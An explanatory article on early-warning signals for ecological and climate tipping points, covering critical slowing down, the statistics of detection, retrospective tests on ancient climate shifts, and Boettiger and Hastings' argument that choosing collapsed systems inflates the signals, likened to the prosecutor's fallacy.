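# The prosecutor's fallacy in early-warning research: what studies of systems that collapsed can and cannot show

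## How early-warning signals work, and what the prosecutor's fallacy is

Early-warning signals are statistical changes in a series of measurements, such as rising variance, that researchers take as signs that a system is close to a sudden and lasting change of state. Ecologists look for them in lakes, fisheries, coral reefs and grasslands, and climate scientists look for them in ocean currents and records of ancient climates. Researchers want such signals because a fish stock may look much the same a year before it collapses as it did ten years earlier, and models of such systems are rarely accurate enough to locate the threshold for collapse. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) gathered the theory that certain symptoms should appear near a threshold in a wide class of systems, so that researchers could look for them without a detailed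 model. The theory is sound within its assumptions, but researchers disagree about how well real records support it, since many of the records come from systems already known to have collapsed. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) likened choosing records in this way to a well-known error about probability in criminal trials.

### Two stable states and a fold

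Shallow lakes are the standard example. Under the same inflow of nutrients, a lake can be clear, with plants growing on the bottom, or clouded by algae. Each state tends to maintain itself. Algae, for instance, shade the bottom and keep the plants from growing back.

The usual picture is a ball in a landscape with two valleys. The ball's position stands for the state of the lake, the valley floors are the two stable states, and the ridge between them is an unstable balance point from which the ball could roll either way. If farms release a little more phosphorus into the lake every year, the clear-water valley becomes shallower and the ridge moves closer to its floor. At some critical load, the floor and the ridge meet and disappear, and the lake must go to the turbid state. Mathematicians call this meeting point a fold bifurcation, or saddle-node bifurcation. To bring the clear water back,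 phosphorus has to be cut well below the critical load, because the turbid valley still exists just below it. Ecologists call this asymmetry hysteresis.

Close to a fold, a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. This is critical slowing down, and a few lines of algebra show where it comes from. The simplest equation with a fold, which Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, take as their starting point, is

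dx/dt = r − x²

where x is the state of the system and r is the slowly changing condition. While r is positive there is a stable state at √r and an unstable one at −√r. Push the system a small distance y away from the stable state, so that x = √r + y. The right-hand side becomes −2√r·y − y², and for a small push the y² term is negligible. The disturbance therefore dies away at the rate 2√r, which is also the distance between the two balance points. As r falls towards zero the balance points close in on each other and the recovery rate goes to zero with them.

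Controlled experiments with lasers and neurons have confirmed the effect. In the models that Scheffer and colleagues reviewed, the slowing typically begins far from the threshold, which would leave time to act. But *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026)<!-- -->, a theoretical paper on systems with several interacting variables, finds that the classical indicators may emerge only very close to the bifurcation.

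### From slow recovery to rising variance and autocorrelation

The direct way to measure recovery would be to disturb the lake and time its return. Nobody can do this routinely to most natural systems, but weather and other accidents disturb them all the time, and the resulting fluctuations carry information about the recovery rate. The standard model for extracting it is

dx = −λx dt + σ dB

Here x is the deviation from the stable state, λ is the recovery rate, σ is the strength of the random disturbances, and dB is a random push, independent from one moment to the next. The first term pulls the system back in proportion to how far it has strayed; the second keeps knocking it about. Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, use a version of this model, the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, to show how the two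 common indicators arise:

variance = σ²/(2λ)

autocorrelation between observations Δt apart = exp(−λΔt)

The disturbances add σ² to the variance per unit of time, while the pull removes 2λ times the current variance, and the two balance when the variance is σ²/(2λ). Between observations spaced Δt apart, a deviation shrinks by the factor exp(−λΔt), so a system that recovers slowly is still close to where it was at the previous observation. This factor is the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each observation and the one before it.

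With observations one time unit apart, the numbers run as follows.

| Recovery rate λ | Disturbance σ | Return time 1/λ | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.37 |

As λ falls from 1 to 0.25, the variance rises from 0.5 to 2 and the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.78. At the fold, the model's variance would be infinite and its autocorrelation would be 1.

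The last row shows a weakness of variance as an indicator. Doubling the strength of the disturbances produces the same variance of 2 in a system that has lost no stability. Judged by variance alone, a lake in a decade of rougher weather would look like a lake near collapse. Autocorrelation does not change in that case, which is one reason researchers like to see the two indicators rise together. But this safeguard is only partial. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) points out that both can rise in a purely linear system, which has no fold, when the disturbances are correlated over time and their character changes.

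The formulas also assume that conditions change slowly enough for the system to stay close to equilibrium. Clarke and colleagues made crude estimates of the ratio of a system's response time to the timescale of climate change, which they set at 50 years. The theory applies only when this ratio is small. They put it between 0.3 and 6 for the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that includes the Gulf Stream, and between 20 and 300 for the Greenland ice sheet. An ice sheet that responds so slowly will be far out of equilibrium as the climate warms, so a flat indicator would be weak evidence that it is safe.

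### How researchers look for the signals

In practice nobody knows λ, and researchers usually have only one record of one system. *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* describes the standard procedure and demonstrates it on a simulated resource under harvest. It uses a simulation because few real records contain a transition, and most of those lack clear evidence that the transition was of the right kind. The harvest rate rose steadily over 1,000 time steps until it had just passed the fold, and the resource collapsed at about step 970.

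The analyst first discards everything after step 970, because the jump would dominate the statistics. Someone monitoring a lake today has no such cutoff. The analyst then removes the trend, because a steadily falling average can produce rising variance and autocorrelation on its own. This is done by fitting a smooth curve through the data and keeping only the deviations from it. Choosing the curve's stiffness takes judgement, since a curve that follows the data too closely removes the fluctuations of interest and one that is too stiff leaves part of the trend behind.

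The analyst then computes the indicator in a moving window, here 485 points long, or half the record. The window usually moves forward one step at a time, and each position gives one value of the variance or the lag-1 autocorrelation. The resulting series shows how the indicator changed as the collapse approached.

Kendall's tau reduces that series to a single number. It is the number of pairs of values that rise over time minus the number that fall, divided by the total number of pairs. The values 0.30, 0.35, 0.33 and 0.40 form six pairs, of which five rise and one falls, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Tau ranges from −1 for a series that only falls to 1 for a series that only rises. In the simulated collapse, the autocorrelation of the detrended data had a tau of 0.944.

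A high tau is easier to get than it seems. Neighbouring windows share all but one of their points, so the indicator drifts smoothly up or down even when nothing is changing. If each window is half as long as the record, only two can fit without overlapping. The textbook significance test for Kendall's tau assumes independent values. Boettiger and Hastings observe that, on overlapping windows, the test will find a significant trend in any large enough data set, whether or not there is a warning signal.

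The last step is therefore to compare the result with a null model, which describes what the data would look like if no transition were approaching. In the worked example, this was a linear model with constant properties, fitted to the detrended data. The analysts used it to generate 1,000 artificial records and computed tau for each. The rise in autocorrelation was clearly significant, with a p-value of 0.001 or less. The rise in standard deviation, the square root of the variance, had a p-value of 0.073 and so missed the conventional 5% level, even though the simulation was built to cross a fold and had 970 evenly spaced observations. Many ecological monitoring programmes have records too short or too coarse for reliable detection, according to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026).

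### Driven transitions and chance transitions

All of this assumes that a slow change in conditions weakens the stable state until it disappears. In such a driven transition, λ declines over a long period, and the signals are meant to detect that decline.

A system can also jump while its conditions stay constant. In a chance transition, or noise-induced tipping, the valley is as deep as it ever was, and a run of random disturbances in the same direction happens to carry the system over the ridge. Since λ has not changed, theory gives no reason to expect a systematic rise in variance or autocorrelation beforehand. (Sudden collapses have other causes too, among them a single outside blow, such as a jump in fishing effort, and a change in conditions too rapid for the system to follow.)

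Chance transitions are rare in any one system, but across many systems some are likely. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes give the probability that a single system undergoes one within a time T as roughly 1 − exp(−T/τ), where τ is a typical waiting time that grows exponentially with the depth of the valley relative to the variance of the disturbances. A lake with a waiting time of 10,000 years has about a 1% chance of collapsing over a century. Among 500 such lakes, we should expect about five collapses in that century, even if none of the lakes has deteriorated. The record of each collapse would look much like that of a driven one, with a long stable stretch followed by a sudden fall.

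Real cases often mix the two. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, describe the realistic scenario as one in which conditions drift towards a bifurcation and noise pushes the system over before it gets there. The drift makes the push far more likely to succeed because the waiting time depends exponentially on the valley's depth. Halving the depth reduces the exponential factor to its square root, so a factor of 10,000 becomes 100. A mixed collapse may well follow a real decline in λ. Pure chance transitions are the problem, because a signal that appears before one cannot be a trace of critical slowing down.

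### The prosecutor's fallacy

In June 1964 someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. She and a neighbour described a young blonde woman running away. The neighbour said the woman had a ponytail and got into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and a moustache. The police arrested a married couple, Malcolm and Janet Collins, who broadly fitted the description. The eyewitness identifications were shaky, so the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor and had him assume a frequency for each of six characteristics, such as one in ten for a partly yellow car and one in four for a man with a moustache. Multiplied together, the figures implied that one couple in 12 million would fit, and the jury convicted the Collinses.

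The California Supreme Court reversed Malcolm Collins's conviction in 1968. Justice Sullivan (1968), in *People v. Collins*, objected that the prosecution had offered no evidence for any of the six frequencies, and that multiplying them was legitimate only if the characteristics were independent, which beards and moustaches plainly are not. His further objection would stand even if the arithmetic were perfect. One in 12 million is the probability that a couple picked at random fits the description. It is not the probability that a couple who fit the description are innocent, which depends on how many other couples could have been there and on the rest of the evidence. Among 12 million couples, one would expect about one to fit by coincidence. The appendix to the opinion works out that, in a population of that size with at least one matching couple, there is a 41% chance of a second. (This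 is the chance that the couple had a double somewhere in the area, a different quantity from the chance that they were innocent.)

*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) traces the name "prosecutor's fallacy" to Thompson and Schumann's *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (1987). An experienced prosecutor had told one of them that if the culprit's blood type occurs in 10% of people and the defendant has it, then the defendant is 90% likely to be guilty. To show the error, they supposed that every lawyer owns a briefcase, as does one person in ten in the general population. A man with a briefcase is not 90% likely to be a lawyer, because non-lawyers far outnumber lawyers.

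The wording of the evidence can make the mistake more likely. Thompson and Schumann gave 144 students a robbery case in which the suspect's hair matched a hair from the robber's mask. When an expert said there was a 2% chance of a match if the suspect were innocent, 16 of 72 students answered that he was exactly 98% likely to be guilty. When the expert said that 2% of people have such hair, about 20,000 in a city of a million, only 3 of 72 gave that answer. Some students made the opposite mistake and gave the match no weight because thousands of people share it. Thompson and Schumann called this the defense attorney's fallacy. It is just as wrong, because a match still raises the probability of guilt.

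### Weighing a signal as evidence

Bayes' theorem answers that question, most conveniently in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis H are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and evidence E changes them like this:

P(H given E) / P(not H given E) = [P(E given H) / P(E given not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

The last bracket holds the prior odds, which are the odds before the evidence is considered. The bracket before it holds the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In Thompson and Schumann's example, the other evidence makes a suspect 20% likely to be guilty, which is odds of 1 to 4. A guilty suspect is certain to match and an innocent one has a 10% chance of matching, so the likelihood ratio is 10. The match raises the odds to 10 to 4, or a probability of 71%. If the suspect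 had initially been only 1% likely to be guilty, the same match would have raised the probability to about 9%, whereas the prosecutor's shortcut gives 90% in both cases.

For early-warning signals, the hypothesis is that a system is approaching a transition, and the evidence is an alarm, meaning that an indicator has risen past some threshold, such as a Kendall's tau of 0.7. The detection rate is the probability of an alarm in a system that is approaching a transition, and the false positive rate is the probability of an alarm in one that isn't. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. If an indicator detects 90% of approaching transitions but also raises an alarm in 80% of stable systems, the ratio is barely above 1 and the indicator is nearly worthless. If it raises an alarm in only 2% of stable systems, the ratio is 45.

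Both rates depend on where the analyst sets the threshold. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. An indicator no better than chance follows the diagonal, and a perfect one reaches the top left corner, where it detects every true case with no false alarms. Boettiger and Hastings used such curves to compare indicators, and complained that researchers had largely overlooked false positives because they tested their signals mainly on systems known to be approaching a transition. Those systems can be used to estimate the detection rate, but estimating the false positive rate requires systems that were not approaching a transition.

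## The case that past collapses show the signals work

Researchers have good reason to test early-warning signals on past collapses. Before anyone looks at a record, theory predicts that autocorrelation will rise ahead of a collapse, and the mathematics is the same for a lake and an ice sheet. A past collapse can therefore count against the theory if autocorrelation stayed flat or fell beforehand.

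Past collapses are almost the only way to test the prediction on the largest systems, since nobody can shut down the Atlantic overturning circulation to see how it fluctuates beforehand. Scheffer and colleagues contrast lakes and rangelands, where researchers can observe many transitions and learn where the thresholds lie, with the climate and the ocean circulation, which are "singular" and offer few chances to do so. But the Earth's climate has shifted abruptly many times, and ice and sediment have preserved some of the fluctuations that came before. On this view, those shifts are natural experiments. Researchers can run real experiments on smaller systems, and *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown* counts laboratory plankton and a whole lake among the successes, alongside the ancient climate records.

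### Eight abrupt climate shifts

The best-known retrospective test is *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues, 2008). According to the paper, nobody had yet found significant slowing down before a shift in real data. Dakos and colleagues examined eight past climate shifts. The oldest is the end of the "greenhouse Earth" about 34 million years ago, when ice caps formed on a planet that had long been warm. Four are the ends of successive ice ages, recorded in the Vostok ice core from Antarctica. The others are the sudden warming of Greenland at the start of the Bølling-Allerød period about 15,000 years ago, the end of the later Younger Dryas cold spell about 11,600 years ago, and the change of North Africa from savanna to desert about 5,000 years ago.

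These records are all indirect measures (proxies) of past climate, such as the carbonate content of Pacific sediment, the share of heavy hydrogen in Antarctic ice, and the amount of desert dust on the sea floor off West Africa.

Dakos and colleagues chose shifts that other scientists already regarded as significant and for which someone had proposed a positive feedback as the mechanism. They state that they did not select the examples based on preliminary results. Records picked for their rising autocorrelation would have been worthless as a test. However, every record they picked ends in a shift, and Boettiger recalls that such examples prompted the selection argument he later published with Hastings.

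They cut each record off before its shift, choosing the cutoffs by eye, close to the dates in the original publications but early to be safe. They then interpolated the data to even spacing and applied what became the standard procedure to the lag-1 autocorrelation, with a window half as long as the record.

Autocorrelation rose before all eight shifts. The textbook test, which is unreliable on overlapping windows, called every trend significant. A better guide is how often artificial records produced a Kendall's tau at least as high. They generated 1,000 such records under each of three null models:

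- The first drew values at random from the detrended record, which keeps their overall distribution but destroys their order.
- The second kept the record's distribution and its frequency spectrum, and with it the overall pattern of autocorrelation.
- The third was a first-order autoregressive model, in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a random disturbance. It had the same mean, variance and lag-1 autocorrelation as the real record.

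Dakos (2011), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, his doctoral thesis, gives the results record by record. The last column below uses the autoregressive null model.

| Shift | Data points before the shift | Kendall's tau | Probability of so high a tau by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of greenhouse Earth | 462 | 0.83 | 0.011 |
| End of the last ice age (Antarctica) | 513 | 0.80 | 0.021 |
| End of the Younger Dryas | 2,111 | 0.69 | 0.055 |
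| Desertification of North Africa | 30 | 0.59 | 0.091 |
| End of the fourth-last ice age | 100 | 0.52 | 0.125 |
| End of the third-last ice age | 122 | 0.43 | 0.234 |
| Start of the Bølling-Allerød | 132 | 0.27 | 0.332 |
| End of the second-last ice age | 150 | 0.17 | 0.386 |

Only the first two records pass the conventional 5% level under all three null models. The Younger Dryas record passes under one of them and narrowly misses under the autoregressive model. Dakos and colleagues acknowledged that about half of the eight trends could well have arisen by chance. The weak results come from the short records, where even a real slowing down would be hard to detect. In the North African record, the points are almost a century apart, which may be too far apart to show the interaction between vegetation and monsoon that supposedly drove the change.

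Their case rests on the eight records taken together. If autocorrelation were equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise in eight records out of eight only once in 256 tries. They used a more refined calculation, Fisher's method, which combines the separate probabilities P into one statistic:

X² = −2 × (ln P₁ + ln P₂ + … + ln P₈)

Small probabilities make this sum large. The values in the table give a sum of 38.5. Chance alone would give 16 on average, and the probability that it would give a sum of at least 38.5 is about 0.001. The combined probability was below 0.003 under all three null models.

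This is fairly good evidence that the results were not due to chance alone, but most of it comes from three long records. Fisher's method gives a probability of about 0.10 for the other five. The method also assumes that the tests are independent, but half of the records come from a single ice core, so any gradual change in how that core preserves the climate could affect several results at once.

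### What the rising autocorrelation means

Dakos and colleagues concluded that slowing down might serve as a universal warning of future shifts. They also concluded that the ancient shifts really were tipping points, since a system approaching a tipping point should slow down. The second conclusion would be valuable to climate scientists, who otherwise have to argue for a specific mechanism in the remote past. But the same eight records cannot fully support both conclusions, because showing that the signal detects tipping points requires independent evidence that the shifts were tipping points, and using the signal as that evidence assumes it is trustworthy.

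They partly addressed this by running the same analysis on three climate models known to cross a fold: one of a planet freezing over, one of the Atlantic circulation collapsing and one of North Africa drying out. Autocorrelation rose in all three, with taus between 0.87 and 0.91, and increases this strong would be very unlikely under any of the null models. They judged the increase comparable to that in the geological records. This is true of the longest records, although even the highest tau from a real record, 0.83, is below the lowest from the models. The exercise shows that the method works on climate-like data when a fold is present, but not that a fold was present 34 million years ago.

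The results also depend on choices in the analysis. Dakos and colleagues varied the window length and the smoothing for the three longest records, and the rise usually survived. Tuning these settings to each record would have given stronger trends, which is some evidence that they had not done so. Interpolation made more difference for some records. Without it, tau fell from 0.69 to 0.34 for the Younger Dryas and from 0.83 to 0.50 for the greenhouse Earth, but rose from 0.43 to 0.67 for the third-last ice age.

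Several of the same researchers ran a tougher check in *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down* (Lenton, Livina and colleagues, 2012). They reanalysed three of the eight records, varied the settings over a wide range, and added a second measure of a system's memory. This measure, detrended fluctuation analysis, tracks how the size of fluctuations grows with the length of the stretch examined.

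The Younger Dryas result held up well, with both measures rising under most settings. The Bølling-Allerød trend was weak and could change sign with the settings, and the researchers thought this warming was probably a chance transition. The end of the last ice age in Antarctica had given one of the two strongest results in 2008. Autocorrelation still rose there under the smoothing choices the researchers considered reasonable, but the second measure fell, and they concluded that the 2008 finding did not appear robust.

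Variance rose before the Bølling-Allerød, mostly fell before the Antarctic warming, and fell under every setting before the end of the Younger Dryas. Lenton and colleagues suggest that the ice sheets were stabilising during the Younger Dryas and releasing meltwater less erratically, which weakened the disturbances to the climate. This is possible, because weaker disturbances can lower the variance by more than a slower recovery raises it. But if a rise in variance counts as a warning and a fall can be explained, then variance can't be used to test whether the signals work, which leaves autocorrelation as the only evidence.

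The most direct recent test measured how the climate recovered from disturbances. Greenland warmed abruptly about twenty times during the last ice age, in what are called Dansgaard-Oeschger events, and each warm phase ended in an abrupt cooling. Lohmann (2025), in *Direct test for critical slowing down before Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, used volcanic eruptions as the disturbances. The response to a single eruption is too noisy to measure, so he averaged over hundreds of them in eight ice-core proxies. Some key proxies showed a larger response and a slower recovery as the coolings approached, as the theory predicts, but the response did not change as the warmings approached.

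Almost all the proxies showed the usual statistical signals before both kinds of transition, though with only weak confidence before the warmings. Lohmann reads this as qualitative agreement between the two methods, since both give stronger evidence for the coolings. The agreement on the coolings is probably the best support the retrospective case has, because it comes from two different methods. The warmings are less reassuring, because a researcher who had only the statistical signals might have reported slowing down that the eruption evidence does not confirm.

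### Two decades of published results

Research on early-warning signals has since spread far beyond ancient climates. In a 2024 review, Dakos and colleagues searched for publications from January 2004 to April 2023 that mentioned both a transition, such as a tipping point, and an indicator, such as a warning sign. They found 887, of which 229 applied an indicator to real data. Of those 229, 43.6% were in ecology and 22.6% in health, with smaller shares in climate, the social sciences and the physical sciences.

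The reviewers recorded how each paper described the performance of its indicators:

| Reported result | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Positive: a warning appeared | 67.8% |
| Mixed: some indicators or data sets gave a warning and others did not | 24.7% |
| Inconclusive: a statistically weak result | 4.8% |
| Negative: no warning, or the opposite of the expected change | 3.4% |

(The published shares add up to slightly more than 100%.) Taken at face value, this record is excellent. Fewer than ten papers reported failures, and about two-thirds of the studies found early-warning signals, in systems as different as lakes, financial markets and human diseases.

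The results for individual indicators are more uneven. The reviewers counted 65 indicators after merging near-duplicates, and 44 of them appeared only once. Results for variance and autocorrelation, the two most used, ranged from positive to negative, while the least-used indicators tended to succeed. The reviewers suggest that researchers designed many of these for a specific system, and a tailored indicator may work better than a generic one. But researchers who design an indicator around a collapse they have already seen can keep adjusting it until it works. An indicator that fails its first test may also go unpublished, so a single success is less informative than a long record of mixed results.

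Dakos and colleagues call the overall result "impressively" positive but give several reasons for caution. Many of the studies used simple systems or controlled laboratory conditions, so they mainly demonstrate the principle. Most of the others were done in hindsight, and knowing that a tipping point occurred may bias researchers towards finding signals before it. Journals favour positive findings, probably even more so in a field that attracts this much attention. The papers also used different statistical methods, null models and significance levels, and the reviewers could not tell to what extent researchers had tried several analyses and reported the one that worked.

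A study counts as positive if it identified a warning, whether or not a collapse followed. The review covers satellite studies of forests that are still standing, and a study that finds rising autocorrelation in such a forest would count as positive although nobody yet knows whether the warning is right. So 67.8% is the share of papers that reported a warning, not the share of collapses that the indicators would have caught.

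### Why the reviewers still see value in the signals

Despite these cautions, Dakos and colleagues conclude that the signals are worth pursuing. They still hope to detect approaching tipping points, and they cite studies suggesting that parts of today's climate may be near one. They also defend a more modest use, comparing the resilience of similar ecosystems in different places. A "resilience map" of a region's forests would show which ones recover more slowly from disturbances, so managers could attend to those first without claiming to know how far any forest is from a threshold.

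This use requires less of the evidence. In the simple model, a forest with higher autocorrelation recovers more slowly, whether or not it has a fold nearby. The signals are also known to have a limitation, which is that they can precede smooth, reversible changes as well as abrupt ones. Ranking forests this way is compatible with that limitation, because a manager may want to know about a slowly recovering forest in either case.

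The comparison depends on the quality of the data. Satellite records often join several instruments together, and a newer instrument with less measurement noise will raise the autocorrelation and lower the variance even if the forest has not changed. The reviewers therefore suggest checking whether the two indicators move in opposite directions. Disturbances such as drought also alter the signals, whether or not the forest has lost stability, and since 2005 the Amazon has had three droughts of a severity expected once in a century. The reviewers recommend computing the same indicators for rainfall, but caution that the forest itself helps to produce the rain.

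### What the past collapses estimate

The retrospective studies provide evidence about prediction only by estimating the detection rate, which is the probability of a signal given a collapse. In theory, this rate should be high for driven transitions, and a low rate would make the signals useless as warnings.

In the eight climate records, the detection rate depends heavily on what counts as a signal. If any rise in autocorrelation counts, the rate was eight out of eight. If only a rise matched by fewer than 5% of the artificial autoregressive records counts, it was two out of eight, or 25%, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 65%. The eight records cannot be used to estimate a false positive rate for the real climate, because they all end in a shift. The artificial records provide one only for invented systems whose properties never change.

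## The argument that choosing collapsed systems inflates the signals

The artificial records that Dakos and colleagues used for comparison were ordinary stretches of a stable process, not selected for how they ended. In their paper on the prosecutor's fallacy, Boettiger and Hastings argued that a stable system shows rising variance and autocorrelation more often before a chance collapse than in ordinary times. If they are right, a comparison with ordinary stretches understates how often the signal would appear before a chance collapse, and the probabilities in the 2008 study are too low for any of the eight shifts that happened by chance.

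### A population that collapses only by chance

To measure the effect, Boettiger and Hastings needed collapses that they knew to be accidents. They simulated a population of n individuals in which births and deaths occur at random, at these average rates per unit of time:

births: b(n) = Kn²/(n² + h²)

deaths: d(n) = en + a

Each individual dies at the rate e, and another a individuals die per unit of time regardless of population size, as under a fixed harvest. In a small population, additional individuals help one another to breed, so births rise faster than the population. In a large one, competition makes births level off at K. The parameter h sets the population size at which competition begins to outweigh this help.

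The values in the paper (K = 500, h = 200, e = 0.5 and a = 180) give the following rates.

| Population | Births | Deaths | What tends to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 250 | 280 | It shrinks further |
| 250 | 305 | 305 | Unstable balance |
| 400 | 400 | 380 | It grows back |
| 504 | 432 | 432 | Stable balance |
| 600 | 450 | 480 | It shrinks back |

A population above 250 tends to return to 504, and one below 250 tends to die out. Ecologists call the lower balance point, 250, an Allee threshold. In the landscape picture, 250 is the ridge and 504 is the valley floor. Raising the parameter a would bring the two together in a fold, but Boettiger and Hastings held every parameter constant. The valley therefore never becomes shallower, and every collapse is a chance transition.

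They started each run at the stable population and, according to the preprint, followed it for 50,000 time units with an observation every 50. The population collapsed in 266 runs. They kept the 500 observations before each collapse, stopping while the population was still above the threshold, much as a researcher would with a real record. They then computed Kendall's tau for the variance and the lag-1 autocorrelation, using the standard window of half the length of the stretch. For comparison, they did the same for stretches of equal length from a random sample of all the runs.

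The taus from the collapsed runs shifted towards positive values for both indicators, and many were well above those from otherwise identical runs that survived. The two sets would have looked alike if choosing the collapsed runs had made no difference. A likelihood-based estimate on the same 266 collapses showed no such bias. Boettiger and Hastings present the taus as histograms and don't give a false positive rate for a particular alarm threshold, so the direction of the bias is clearer than its size.

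They repeated the analysis with a second model, adapted from one that Robert May published in 1977, to check that the effect did not depend on the Allee threshold:

X(t+1) = X(t) × exp[r(1 − X(t)/K) − aX(t)^(Q−1)/(X(t)^Q + H^Q)]

In this model, which runs in discrete time steps, the population grows towards a limit K while predators, which can eat only a limited amount, remove part of it. With r = 0.75, K = 10, a = 1.7, Q = 3 and H = 1, the population has stable states near 6.6 and 0.8 and a threshold near 3.3, so a collapse leaves a small population instead of none. The taus were biased in a similar way, again mainly towards positive values.

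### The number of runs and the spacing of observations

The preprint gives the number of runs of the first model as 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another. The larger figure is very probably right. Boettiger and Hastings say that a collapse like the one they illustrate occurs in only 1% of simulations, and 266 out of 20,000 is 1.3%, whereas 266 out of 1,000 would be 27%. Boettiger's code for a follow-up with the same model, in *Prosecutor Fallacy As Large Deviations* (2013), also generates 20,000 runs.

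The interval of 50 time units between observations is also doubtful. A small deviation from this population's stable point shrinks by about two-thirds in four time units. Observations 50 units apart would therefore be practically independent, and an entire collapse could happen between two of them.

In his open notebook entry *prosecutor's fallacy initial look*, Boettiger describes a first attempt with 1,000 runs, of which 129 collapsed. The trends in variance looked the same in the collapsed and surviving runs, and he suspected that the fluctuation that caused a collapse was too fast for his sampling to catch. In a later entry, *finer sampling in prosecutor's fallacy* (Boettiger, 2012), he recorded 50,000 observations over 5,000 time units, or one every 0.1 units. The bias now appeared, most strongly for variance.

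The collapse rates fit this account. If 12.9% of runs collapse in 50,000 time units, about 1.4% should collapse in 5,000, which is close to 266 out of 20,000 (1.3%). The preprint therefore seems to describe the timing of the first attempt alongside the results of a later one. This limits where the finding applies but does not undermine it. The bias arises only in records with several observations during the final fluctuation. Yearly samples from a lake that recovers from disturbances within weeks would not show it.

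### Why a chance collapse raises both indicators

A population that drifts down to 400 has 400 births for every 380 deaths, so it tends to recover. The longer it stays there, the more likely it is to recover. Most populations that reach 250 therefore get there quickly, through a run of losses with few gains in between.

Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, support this with a result from large deviation theory, the branch of probability that deals with rare fluctuations. For a fluctuation of size L in a system with noise of strength σ, the waiting time grows like exp(L²/σ²), while the duration of the final excursion grows only like log(L/σ). If these formulas are taken literally, going from L = 3σ to L = 6σ makes the wait about 500 billion times longer and the excursion only about 60% longer. A system may therefore stay near its stable point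 for a very long time and then leave it almost as fast as it would normally return.

In the simulated population, the average pull would raise numbers from 275 to 450 in about ten time units, so a fall from 450 to 275 that ends in collapse should take about as long. The 266 collapses in 20,000 runs of 5,000 time units each suggest that the average wait for a collapse is more than 300,000 time units.

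A short invented series shows what such an excursion does to the indicators. Suppose a population's deviations from its stable point are

1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, −1, −2, −3, −4, −6

Between a window over the first eight values and a window over the last eight, the variance rises from 0.75 to 4.5 and the lag-1 autocorrelation rises from 0.17 to 0.58. On a plot, these increases would look like the textbook warning. The variance rises because the last values are far from the rest. The autocorrelation rises because consecutive values in the final run are close together relative to the spread of the whole window.

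But the system has not slowed down. If the run of losses had stopped at −3, the population would have recovered at the same rate as ever. This false alarm differs from the one that precedes some smooth, reversible changes, in which recovery does slow. Boettiger (2012) draws the same distinction in *prosecutors fallacy*, a post on the paper's publication.

One might reply that these systems did collapse, so the warning was correct. Boettiger and Hastings answer that a collapse was still unlikely at the moment when someone would have had to make the forecast. The model's birth and death rates bear them out. Of the populations that fall to 400, fewer than one in a thousand go on to cross 250 before they recover to 504. Even at 300, only about one in eight do. (The ecologist John Drake disagreed, and proposed using the pattern to forecast chance collapses.)

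### How much of a trend an excursion can explain

Boettiger and Hastings note that an excursion matters only if it fills a significant part of the moving window. A rough calculation gives an idea of how large that part must be. Suppose the indicator has no trend until the excursion enters the window, and from then on each value is higher than all the earlier ones. If this happens in the last fraction f of the window positions, Kendall's tau will average

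1 − (1 − f)²

which is the share of pairs that include at least one of the late positions. An excursion that affects the last tenth of the positions gives a tau of 0.19, and one that affects the last half gives 0.75.

A window half as long as the record has about half as many positions as the record has data points. This makes it possible to estimate how long an excursion would have to be to produce the taus that Dakos and colleagues found.

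| Record | Data points | Kendall's tau | Excursion needed to produce it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of greenhouse Earth | 462 | 0.83 | About 135 points |
| End of the last ice age | 513 | 0.80 | About 140 points |
| End of the Younger Dryas | 2,111 | 0.69 | About 470 points |
| Desertification of North Africa | 30 | 0.59 | 5 or 6 points |

The formula assumes the largest effect an excursion could have, so the real requirement is probably higher. Dakos and colleagues also placed their cutoffs early, which should have removed part of any excursion. An excursion could take up more than a quarter of the greenhouse Earth record only if the system took a comparably long time to recover from disturbances. In the North African record, however, a few points would be enough.

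The bias is a serious problem mainly for short records, most of which gave weak results anyway. It is a less convincing explanation for the results from the three long records that supply most of the statistical evidence, although a shorter excursion could still have added to a chance trend.

### Whether an earlier cutoff would remove the bias

The final excursion causes the bias, and Boettiger and Hastings concede that cutting each record at the stable point, before the excursion starts, would remove it in principle. Boettiger recalls that the question came up during peer review, and the published reply is that nobody can identify the right place to cut.

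Analysts do not know where the stable point is, and they cannot safely estimate it from earlier observations, because the stable point moves as a system approaches a fold. In the simulation, with a at 180, a population of 400 is about 100 below its stable point and partway through an excursion. If a growing harvest had raised a to 200, close to the fold at about 202, births and deaths would balance at exactly 400, and the same population would be at rest at the bottom of a much shallower valley. An analyst who sees a decline from 504 to 400 would want to discard it in the first case and keep it in the second, but cannot tell from the population level which case it is.

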